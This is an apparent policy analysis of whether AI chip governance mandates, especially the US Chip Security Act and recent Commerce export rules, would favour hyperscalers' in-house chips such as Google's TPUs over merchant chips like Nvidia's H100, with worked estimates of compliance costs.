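# Exempting in-house cloud chips from AI chip governance mandates: the effect on competition

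## Merchant chips, in-house chips and the governance features proposed for them

AI chip governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the specialised processors that train and run it. Some proposals would require companies to build controls into the chips, such as a way to check which country a chip is in or a lock that stops it from running without a valid licence. Lawmakers who back such mandates are mostly concerned about smuggling, so they focus on chips that one company sells to another. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips for their own data centres. A law that covered only sold chips would exempt these, and could give their owners a cost advantage over the firms that sell chips and the smaller clouds that buy them.

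### Who designs, makes, buys and runs an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind machine learning, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers. It does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. One chip is far from enough for a large model, so developers link many thousands with fast connections and divide the work among them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a company at the frontier uses.

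Several firms are involved in making and operating each of those chips. For example, Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the silicon using machines from the Dutch firm ASML and others. Cloud companies and AI developers buy the finished hardware and run it in data centres, and the cloud companies rent computing time to customers. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. They conclude that rules on these chips could leave most other activity unaffected.

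The H100 is a merchant chip, meaning its designer sells it to other companies. AMD and several startups also sell merchant chips. After the sale, the designer no longer has physical control of the chip. It may sit in a data centre run by Microsoft or by a neocloud (a smaller cloud company that rents out chips it has bought, usually Nvidia's), or it may go to a reseller and from there to somewhere it is not supposed to go.

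Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the best-known in-house, or captive, chip. Google designs it, has an outside factory make it, installs it in its own data centres, trains its own models on it and rents out time on it through Google Cloud. Amazon and Microsoft do much the same with their Trainium and Maia chips. When one company carries out successive stages of production like this, economists call it vertical integration. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, are only partly integrated, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Nvidia chips in great numbers and rent them out alongside their own. The distinction between in-house and merchant chips is also becoming less clear as Google and Amazon move towards outside sales.

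### What the proposed features do

A governance feature is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that lets an outside party verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, describes twenty mechanisms broadly of this kind, some of them far from ready. Ansari criticizes policy papers because they tend to discuss all the mechanisms at the same level of abstraction, as if every one were already available. Four of the twenty matter most for a mandate on chips.

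Of the proposed features, location verification is the closest to use. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,500 kilometres. The estimate is loose because real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, but a smuggler can add delay to make a chip look farther away and cannot make it look nearer. Timings from several servers narrow the area. The method depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracts it can have another computer reply from the approved country while the chip works elsewhere.

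Nvidia already has a commercial tool, Fleet Intelligence, that uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act (the main American bill on the subject), has since said that people at Nvidia told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nobody put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The tool is better evidence of feasibility than the conversation, although it is much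 easier to locate the chips of a customer who cooperates than those of one who is hiding them.

Location verification is meant to stop smuggling, above all to China. O'Gara and colleagues add that it would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. It would also help sellers, because a government that trusts the checks has less reason to extend export controls to more countries. Operator attestation is a low-technology substitute that needs no change to the chip. The company running the chips certifies at intervals that it can account for all of them, which takes much less engineering but relies much more on trust. A draft of the Chip Security Act before the House Rules Committee lists periodic certifications, along with on-site audits, among the acceptable security mechanisms.

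Operating licences go further because they can stop a chip from working. The chip runs only while it holds a valid cryptographic permission, which the licensor has to renew. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, each guarding some essential logic. A block generates a random number so that nobody can replay an old licence, checks the licensor's signature against a key in its permanent memory, and then counts down an allowance of use. When the allowance runs out, the logic it guards stops. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. But silicon is only part of the cost, and nobody had a working prototype of on-chip mechanisms like this when Ansari surveyed them. O'Gara and colleagues see licences as a tool for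 a future in which the risks of AI development warrant them, or for dealings with less trusted buyers.

Usage metering records how much work a chip has done. It could let regulators check how many arithmetic operations went into training a model, a purpose that has little to do with smuggling. Some laws attach duties to a model based on that number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and a US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Ansari points out that regulators have no independent way to check these figures and rely on what developers report.

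A single chip cannot measure a whole training run. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip over three thousand years. Developers divide the work among tens of thousands of chips, and a regulator who wants the total has to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues therefore pair reports on training with checks on how the chips in a cluster connect. They want the reports to cover details such as the data and training techniques without exposing the developer's secrets. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but engineers added them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari judges that proper metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus four more years before enough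 of the new chips are in use. Until then, cloud companies' billing records, which already include chip-hours and hardware types, are a usable but incomplete substitute.

The other features all depend on the last item, tamper evidence, because they run on hardware held by the party they are meant to check, who may have plenty of money and time to interfere with it. Making a chip tamper-proof against a state is probably impossible. Ansari argues for a lower standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, in which interference can be possible as long as it leaves a trace that an inspector can find. This standard requires someone to inspect the chips.

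These purposes apply differently to in-house chips. A TPU that stays in Google's building never changes hands, which removes most of the smuggling risk apart from theft and dishonest staff. The need to check how a company trains its models is the same whether it bought its chips or designed them. If anything, checking is harder with in-house chips, since the company being checked also built the hardware that does the measuring.

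### Competitive neutrality

An exemption of this kind might violate what competition economists call competitive neutrality, the principle that rules should not give one class of competitor an advantage unrelated to its efficiency or to the risk it poses. Australia made the principle official policy in the 1990s so that government businesses would not gain an edge over private rivals merely through state ownership. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, later developed it in its work on competition between state-owned and private companies. Its competition committee examined the subject in depth in 2004, according to the chronology in the OECD's *Competitive neutrality*, looking at advantages such as cheap finance, tax breaks, and exemption from competition law. In 2011, Capobianco and Christiansen's *Competitive Neutrality and State-Owned Enterprises* defined the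 principle in terms of ownership alone, so that no business should gain or lose solely because of who owns it. The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality* (2012) makes the economic case that when some producers are unduly handicapped, work no longer goes to whoever can do it most efficiently.

The idea has since spread beyond state firms. In 2021 the OECD's governing council recommended that governments keep a level playing field in their "ownership, regulation or activity in the market". The OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit*, a guide to putting the recommendation into practice, applies the idea to unequal treatment among private competitors. One of its examples, close to the chip case, is a product standard that gives an advantage to the competitors already using it.

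Applying the competitive neutrality principle to integrated and non-integrated chip designers goes a step further. The recommendation asks for "equivalent rules irrespective of their ownership, location or legal form", and vertical integration is not on that list. Still, the principle concerns regulation that favours some competitors, so it would be odd if it didn't cover a rule that spares a company because it uses its own product. The word "undue" limits the principle more seriously. Calvet Bademunt and Flaherty (2021), in *The Promotion of Competitive Neutrality by Competition Authorities*, accept unequal rules where an overriding public objective calls for them, provided the exception is transparent, proportionate and open to periodic review. The principle can therefore allow an exemption for in-house chips, but requires a reason for it. The absence of smuggling risk may justify exempting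 TPUs from a location check without justifying an exemption from metering.

### Two markets that an exemption could tilt

A law could require governance features on chips that companies sell but exempt chips that they keep. Whether this would favour the integrated clouds, and by how much, can differ between the sale of chips and the rental of computing power.

Nvidia, AMD and the startups compete for chip buyers, and some of the biggest buyers can make their own chips. The compliance cost gap, *c*, is the extra cost per chip that the mandate puts on a covered seller but not on an exempt one. The seller raises its price by a share of this cost, the pass-through *ρ*. The buyer then pays *ρc* more per chip, and the seller's margin falls by (1 − *ρ*)*c*. When a hyperscaler chooses between ordering more Nvidia chips and making more of its own, the mandate shifts the comparison by *ρc* per chip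 towards its own.

In the rental market, the sellers are the clouds. A neocloud that rents out a chip for *H* hours over its life has to recover an extra *ρc*/*H* on each hour. Google has the same extra cost when it rents out Nvidia chips, but not when it rents out its own TPUs. The exemption therefore favours in-house chips over merchant chips, and it favours a company only to the extent that the company has in-house chips its customers are willing to use.

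Who bears the cost depends on pass-through. If Nvidia absorbs the whole cost (*ρ* = 0), rental prices don't change and only the merchant designers lose. If it passes on the whole cost, the neoclouds pay it, and Nvidia loses only the orders that the higher price drives away. If O'Gara and colleagues are right that verified chips might win sellers access to countries that would otherwise face export controls, extra sales would offset some of *c*, and the gap could even have the opposite sign. Part of the effect would show up in neither market, because Google also trains its own models on TPUs without buying or renting them from anyone.

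Congress already treats the two markets separately. According to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, some Chinese AI companies rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because they cannot buy the chips, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate these rentals.

### Where mandates stand

No mandate for governance features was in force at the start of December 2026. The closest proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and in July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that by late November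 the bill contained several measures on China's access to AI chips. On 3 December, however, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* still described location trackers as something Congress was considering. Without waiting for a mandate, Nvidia told some overseas neoclouds, which are clouds that specialise in AI computing, on 30 November that they must use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 merchant chips.

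## How the wording of a mandate decides which chips escape it

A mandate can exempt in-house chips without mentioning them. Every legal duty starts with an event, which lawyers call a trigger, and the duty doesn't apply to a chip that never goes through that event. A law on chips could use a chip's design, sale, export or operation as its trigger. Only a sale trigger exempts in-house chips as a class. The Chip Security Act has an export trigger, whose effects are less obvious.

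### Four possible triggers

If a law required location verification on every AI chip that a company sells, it would cover Nvidia's H100s but not the TPUs that Google installs in its own data centres. Google could even rent out time on those TPUs without having to comply, because it would be selling a computing service and not the chips. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, has a similar condition. Its duties are triggered by "making available on the market", which means supplying a product for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not the recipient pays. An H100 sold to a neocloud in Frankfurt meets this definition. A TPU that Google installs in its own data centre in Belgium probably does not, because the European Commission's general guide to product law excludes products that a company makes for its own use,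 unless a particular law covers them.

This is only probable because the guide's test is a transfer between two legal persons, and a large company consists of many. If one Google subsidiary owns the Belgian building and another supplies the TPUs, a lawyer could argue that a supply has taken place. Google also develops its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company, and pays Broadcom for them, so a carelessly worded mandate that applies to sales might cover Broadcom's sale of TPUs to Google. A legislature that wanted to cover or exempt in-house chips would do better to name them.

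Many duties in the EU's AI Act apply when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". A company that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants therefore has the same duties as one that sells the tool. The Act regulates AI systems, not chips, but a chip law with the same wording would cover a Google TPU in Belgium from the day Google switched it on.

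Even the AI Act doesn't use this trigger throughout, since its duties for general-purpose models start when a provider places the model on the market. An explanatory recital excludes a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer can avoid those duties by keeping its model in-house, much as Google can with its chips under the Cyber Resilience Act.

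A design trigger would be the broadest, because every chip has a designer. It would cover both Google's TPU and Nvidia's H100, including chips that never leave the United States. The closest rule in force, which the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026, works through the factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a factory needs a licence to pass on certain advanced chips unless their designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers with headquarters in Israel, for example, cannot get "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless they are already "approved". The rule limits who may have chips made and does not require any governance feature. But TSMC makes chips for both Google and Nvidia, so a check at the factory applies to both.

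A mandate triggered by export covers in-house chips abroad but not chips that stay in the United States, whoever designed them. American export law defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the country in any manner, even without a sale. Google exports a TPU when it ships one from Iowa to its own data centre in Finland. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user within one foreign country.

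Since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, many of them reach Europe without passing through the United States. The United States still claims control over them because they come from American technology, and its law treats the shipment as a reexport. A TPU that goes from TSMC's factory to Google's data centre in Taiwan crosses no border, so it would be covered only if the handover from TSMC to Google were a change of end user, which is arguable.

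### The Chip Security Act, clause by clause

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the House's annual defence bill, contains the text of the Chip Security Act. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce adds.

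The clause applies to the product and does not mention a sale. It also doesn't say who has to comply, but Commerce must ask for public comments on guidance clarifying which categories of persons the duty covers. For a TPU in Google's Finnish data centre, the duty would presumably fall on Google. For an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian neocloud, it could fall on Nvidia, the reseller or the neocloud, and whichever company it was would bear the compliance cost gap.

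Under a rule of construction near the end of the bill, nothing in it directs Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The rule does not forbid Commerce from doing so, and another rule leaves its other enforcement powers unchanged. But the bill's main duty starts with export, so the bill gives Commerce no basis for a domestic mandate.

Coverage follows export-control classification numbers, the codes Commerce uses to sort controlled goods. The main code for AI chips, 3A090, depends mostly on performance. Commerce calculates a score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, regardless of whether anyone can buy the chip. A score of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under control. An H100 scores about 16,000, and Ironwood, the TPU Google introduced in 2025, scores about 37,000.

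The bill then limits coverage to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, had only "marketed" in the corresponding passages. Google has marketed computing time on TPUs for years, but it is hard to call a chip marketed when nobody can buy it. Google could have argued that the July wording excluded its TPUs, and Microsoft would have had a stronger case for Maia, which it has used mainly to run its own services. The word "designed" defeats this argument, because both companies design these chips for data centres.

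Companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, are not responsible for the mechanism. They might still have to supply information, because Commerce may keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad and may require anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale or distribution to contribute to it. The record would include Google's TPUs in Finland.

The bill also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a set area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The operating licences that Ansari describes go well beyond what the bill requires. The July 2025 draft had Commerce study "workload verification methods", which are close to usage metering, but the June 2026 text no longer lists them.

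Commerce can accept an audit or inventory at the site, an attestation by the operator, location verification through timed pings, or any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. Companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and any other entity that Commerce finds reliable can use attestation. The American company must certify that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

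Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce chooses among the options, so operators cannot insist on the lightest one. Rehman, who disclaims legal training, also objects that audits need only be "periodic", which may give an operator time to move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. The objection seems at least as strong against periodic attestations, which involve no inspector.

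Under the clause that leaves the most room for unequal treatment, Commerce "may require chip security mechanisms that vary by geographical region and by party", in light of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept an attestation from Microsoft in Ireland but demand pings from every chip in a Malaysian neocloud. It could also treat the two alike, because the clause permits variation without requiring it.

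### Five cases

Five chips show where the June 2026 text draws its lines.

| Chip | Does the duty apply? | Could the operator attest? |
|---|---|---|
| TPU in Google's data centre in Iowa | No | Not needed |
| TPU in Google's own data centre in Finland | Yes | Yes, if Commerce accepts attestation |
| TPU that Google sells to a foreign company | Yes | Only if Commerce finds the buyer reliable |
| Nvidia chip that Microsoft runs in Ireland | Yes | Yes, if Commerce accepts attestation |
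| Nvidia chip that a foreign neocloud buys | Yes | Only if Commerce finds the buyer reliable |

If Google replaced its TPUs in Finland with Nvidia chips, its legal position would not change. If it sold those TPUs to a Finnish company, the buyer would need a finding from Commerce before it could attest. The rule therefore treats American companies that keep control of their chips differently from all other operators, whichever chips they use. In Iowa even the operator doesn't matter, because neither Google's TPUs nor a neocloud's Nvidia chips are subject to the duty.

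Smaller American clouds would be treated like the hyperscalers. CoreWeave, a neocloud from New Jersey, could attest for its data centres in Europe, while Nebius, a similar company in Amsterdam, would need the Commerce Department to find it reliable. A European cloud that designed its own chips would be no better off than Nebius if American export law reached those chips, so designing chips in-house does not help by itself.

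The bill is unclear about what a reliable foreign operator would have to do, because its condition about continuous control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries. Perhaps a foreign neocloud on Commerce's reliable list could attest without meeting any such condition, which seems odd for a bill about smuggling. Or an American company may have to control the chips in every case, but then adding foreign entities to the clause achieves very little.

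In-house chips would still have an advantage on average. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all American, so every in-house chip they keep abroad could qualify by attestation, while only some of Nvidia's foreign sales go to American clouds. Resale might widen this advantage slightly. A cloud that sells its old H100s abroad makes a new transfer, possibly to a buyer who cannot attest, which could lower the chips' resale value. Google doesn't have this problem with chips it never resells.

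Who can attest for a chip also depends on the contract. If Google put TPUs in a foreign customer's building but still operated, repaired and disposed of them itself, it could probably attest for them as it does for those in its own data centers. Nvidia could try the same, but it would have to take over running its customers' clusters. That change is much easier for a company that already runs a cloud than for one that only sells chips.

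### How the attestation clause got there

The original bill did not include attestation. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and Huizenga introduced the House companion later that month. The bill gave Commerce 180 days to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" location verification before export. This requirement would have applied equally to a TPU bound for Google's data centre in Finland and an H100 bound for a Malaysian reseller.

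The July 2025 draft, which shows the old and new wording together, introduced the menu of options. It allowed "periodic certifications" by American companies or their subsidiaries that kept control and operation of their chips. It also doubled the deadline to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", so the protection no longer had to be in the chip. But the main duty still called for mechanisms that "implement location verification", and it is hard to see how a signed certificate does that.

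In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version without this problem. The main duty, as Rehman quotes it, now required "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", which a certificate can more plausibly provide. Rehman counts about four options in the March text. The drafts before and after it also have four, including the operator's certificate, so the March version very probably included the certificate too. Rehman assumes that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines.

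The June 2026 text renamed the certificates "attestations" and opened them to entities outside the United States that Commerce finds reliable. Unlike the July 2025 text, it requires control to extend to repair and disposal, but it also weakened the main duty. The March text required the mechanisms to work "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June text requires this only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce must send to Congress within 210 days of enactment. If Commerce recommended only attestation for low-risk operators, the law would require nothing more of them.

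None of these wordings is certain to become law. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another; *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. An amendment that is offered may not be adopted, and in late November Cotton was still urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. Shepardson and colleagues don't specify which chip measures the Senate's defence bill contained by then.

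News coverage describes Cotton's bill as requiring chipmakers to track the location of their processors and report suspected diversions. This is closer to the May 2025 text than to the June 2026 menu of options, though a news summary is weak evidence of a bill's wording. If the final law required tracking of every exported chip, Google would need it for its chips in Finland and Microsoft for its chips in Ireland, and most of the difference between operators would disappear.

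On 3 December the bill gained the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export-control legislation. He backed a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. The same day, Marketplace quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, as saying there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Congress had not settled on a final text, which Rehman expected during December. If the chip measures are left out of the defence bill, they will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has called for export-control bills to become law, is due to take over Scott's committee then.

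### The line that Commerce has already drawn

The Commerce Department has treated operators differently without waiting for Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau chose because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. It excludes chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) interprets the exclusion as covering both the final recipient of a shipment and the end user.

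So the rule treats American clouds in Southeast Asia differently. Nvidia can ship to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, and Google can send TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore. Either chip needs a licence if the buyer is a Singaporean neocloud. The same distinction appears in the five cases, but here it is already law and does not depend on Commerce's choice of mechanism. The rule requires licences and reports, but no function in the chip. Holland & Knight describe a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only entities with prior approval.

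Another part of the rule uses something close to an operation trigger. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that Commerce had long advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on the same performance scale that Commerce uses to classify chips, roughly equal to 750 H100s or 325 Ironwood TPUs. It applies to the combined capacity of data centres that work as a linked whole.

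The owner or operator of a foreign data centre also needs authorization if, after the chips have arrived, it starts to rent above the threshold to such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt. In the Bureau's summary, the exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country licence. An American cloud that rents TPUs in Finland to a large Chinese developer would therefore seem to need a licence, just as a foreign neocloud would for Nvidia chips. Renting out the same TPUs in Iowa would seem not to need one, because the requirement still depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad.

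This part of the rule may be legally weaker than the rest. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed regulating such rentals required a new statute. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

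The remote-access control applies the same threshold to in-house and merchant chips, but a company that exports to itself can comply more easily. To show that it has no knowledge of a prohibited use, an exporter must obtain and keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve this before shipping. Nvidia needs these records from every neocloud it supplies abroad, while Google already has them when it sends TPUs to its own data centre, because it checks those customers itself.

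## What a governance feature costs a chip seller

An exemption helps Google only if Nvidia, AMD or a startup has to pay compliance costs that Google doesn't. Published estimates of this difference come mostly from researchers and advocacy groups, and they vary widely, partly because they cover different features. A location check that runs as software on chips already in use might cost its seller less than a million dollars, while a lock inside the chip could take years of redesign.

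### Fixed costs, unit costs and lost sales

A seller has to pay engineers to design and test the feature before it can sell any compliant chips. It then pays a little more for each chip, perhaps for extra silicon or for inspections of the data centre where the chip is installed. The feature may slow the chip down or delay its launch. Some buyers may refuse a chip that reports its location to an American company.

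The engineering and unit costs fit a simple formula:

*c* = *F*/*N* + *u*

*F* is the fixed cost, *N* is the number of chips sold, *u* is the cost of each extra chip and *c* is the resulting cost per chip. If the exempt company spends nothing, *c* equals the compliance cost gap. Google might have to write attestations for its TPUs abroad under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which would reduce the gap by their cost.

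Suppose *F* is $60 million, *u* is zero and a chip sells for $30,000. These figures and the sales volumes in the table are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic.

| Chips sold | Fixed cost per chip | Share of a $30,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | $10 | 0.03% |
| 500,000 | $120 | 0.4% |
| 40,000 | $1,500 | 5% |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | 20% |

A company selling 6 million chips would pay only $10 per chip for the mandated feature, while a startup selling 10,000 would pay $6,000. The startup would pay that much even if the mandate also covered TPUs, so the exemption does not cause its disadvantage. But the exemption makes the disadvantage worse, because the startup would face one rival that pays $10 per chip and another that pays nothing.

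In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) make a rough guess at how much extra cost would significantly burden AI developers. They suggest 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the feature, and 20% if senior decision-makers support it. At the assumed price, a seller needs about 40,000 sales to stay within 5%. The real threshold may be somewhat lower, because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre.

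A startup can also reduce its share of *F* by using the same security module or network of checking servers as other sellers, which spreads the cost over their combined sales. The sellers might not cooperate, though, especially if the obvious supplier is Nvidia.

Buyers should treat lost speed much like a higher price. If a feature slows a $30,000 chip by 1%, a buyer should want roughly $300 off, which is thirty times the fixed cost per chip for the largest seller in the table. A small slowdown would therefore matter far more to Nvidia than the cost of engineering the feature.

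Delay reduces *N* as well as postponing revenue. Suppose the startup would have sold its 10,000 chips evenly over two years, but the feature delays the launch by six months and a rival's new chip still ends sales on the original date. The startup now sells 7,500 chips, and its fixed cost per chip rises to $8,000. It also loses the profit on the other 2,500 chips, which is $25 million at an assumed $10,000 a chip. It loses much less if its customers are willing to wait. Nvidia could sell older chips that already comply during such a delay, whereas a startup may have only one product.

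### Location checks in software

*F* depends heavily on whether the chip can already prove its identity. Timed location checks rely on a secret key inside the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie as saying that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain one. Representative Foster and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. A startup whose chip has no such key would need new silicon before it could offer the same check through software.

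For chips that do have a key, supporters of a mandate tend to cite an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a pure-software system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At $1 million, the cost would be about 17 cents per chip across 6 million chips, and only $100 per chip even for the startup with 10,000.

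This leaves little money for the servers that send the pings. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, that checks near the world's major data centres would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, so even the low end would exceed the first estimate within months. Over five years, the high end would be $62.5 million, close to the *F* in the worked example. The two estimates are consistent only if sellers use existing servers, which may be possible. In a demonstration on an H100, the engineers used servers from Google Cloud Run.

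The difference between $1 million and $62.5 million is negligible for Nvidia, but it would raise the cost to the startup from $100 to more than $6,000 a chip. The startup's cost therefore depends heavily on whether each seller has to build its own network. If the government ran the servers, or let sellers share them, software checks would cost a small company very little.

The H100 demonstration is good evidence that the basic method is easy to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a commentary in favour of the bill, reports that a small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. It also gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles for such checks, which is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. The foundation accepts that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware,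 but argues that faking the location of many thousands of chips at once would be hard.

A prototype leaves out much of what a seller would have to pay for, such as running servers on several continents and investigating chips that stop replying. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timed checks also show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using the checks as a first line of detection and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and AI can now fake the footage.

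The cost of inspections rises with the number of sites, which again favours big orders. If a visit costs an assumed $20,000, it adds $2 a chip at a site with 10,000 chips and more than $300 a chip at a site with 64. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in September that pings were the cheapest of the options in the bill. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. If both are right, a seller has little reason to prefer inspections, except for data centres with no outside network connection.

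### How Nvidia's own location software works

Nvidia has already paid for much of a software-based governance system. Its Fleet Intelligence service began as a tool for customers to check whether their chips are overheating, idle or misconfigured. Nvidia says in its technical introduction to the service that it drew on its experience running hundreds of thousands of its own GPUs, and that cloud companies such as Lambda and IREN tried early versions.

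The customer installs a software agent on each machine that holds GPUs. The agent reads data on power, temperature, errors and network connections, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It cannot change the machine's settings. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what data it sends. The service is free and shows customers their chips on a dashboard, grouped by location.

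Fleet Intelligence also checks the integrity of the chips every day, or whenever the customer requests it. The agent collects measurements of each GPU's current configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but doesn't by itself show where the GPU is. To locate it, Nvidia combines server data with communication delays, as EconoTimes described.

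The signed checks work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Fleet Intelligence provides monitoring but no attestation. Nvidia's evidence of an H100's location therefore seems to depend more on software the customer runs, which makes it easier to fake. The H100 demonstration suggests that the chip could support stronger evidence than Fleet Intelligence provides.

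When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said the service was optional and that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software is now compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, so that Nvidia can verify the identity and location of their chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also plans its own physical inspections after delivery, but has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

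Under a location mandate, Nvidia would have to pay only for what Fleet Intelligence does not already do. A competitor could copy ideas from the open-source agent, but the signed checks depend on keys in Nvidia's chips and on Nvidia's verification service, so AMD or a startup would have to build its own equivalent. The mandate might therefore cost Nvidia less than it costs its merchant rivals, even though lawmakers have Nvidia in mind.

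### Features that need new silicon

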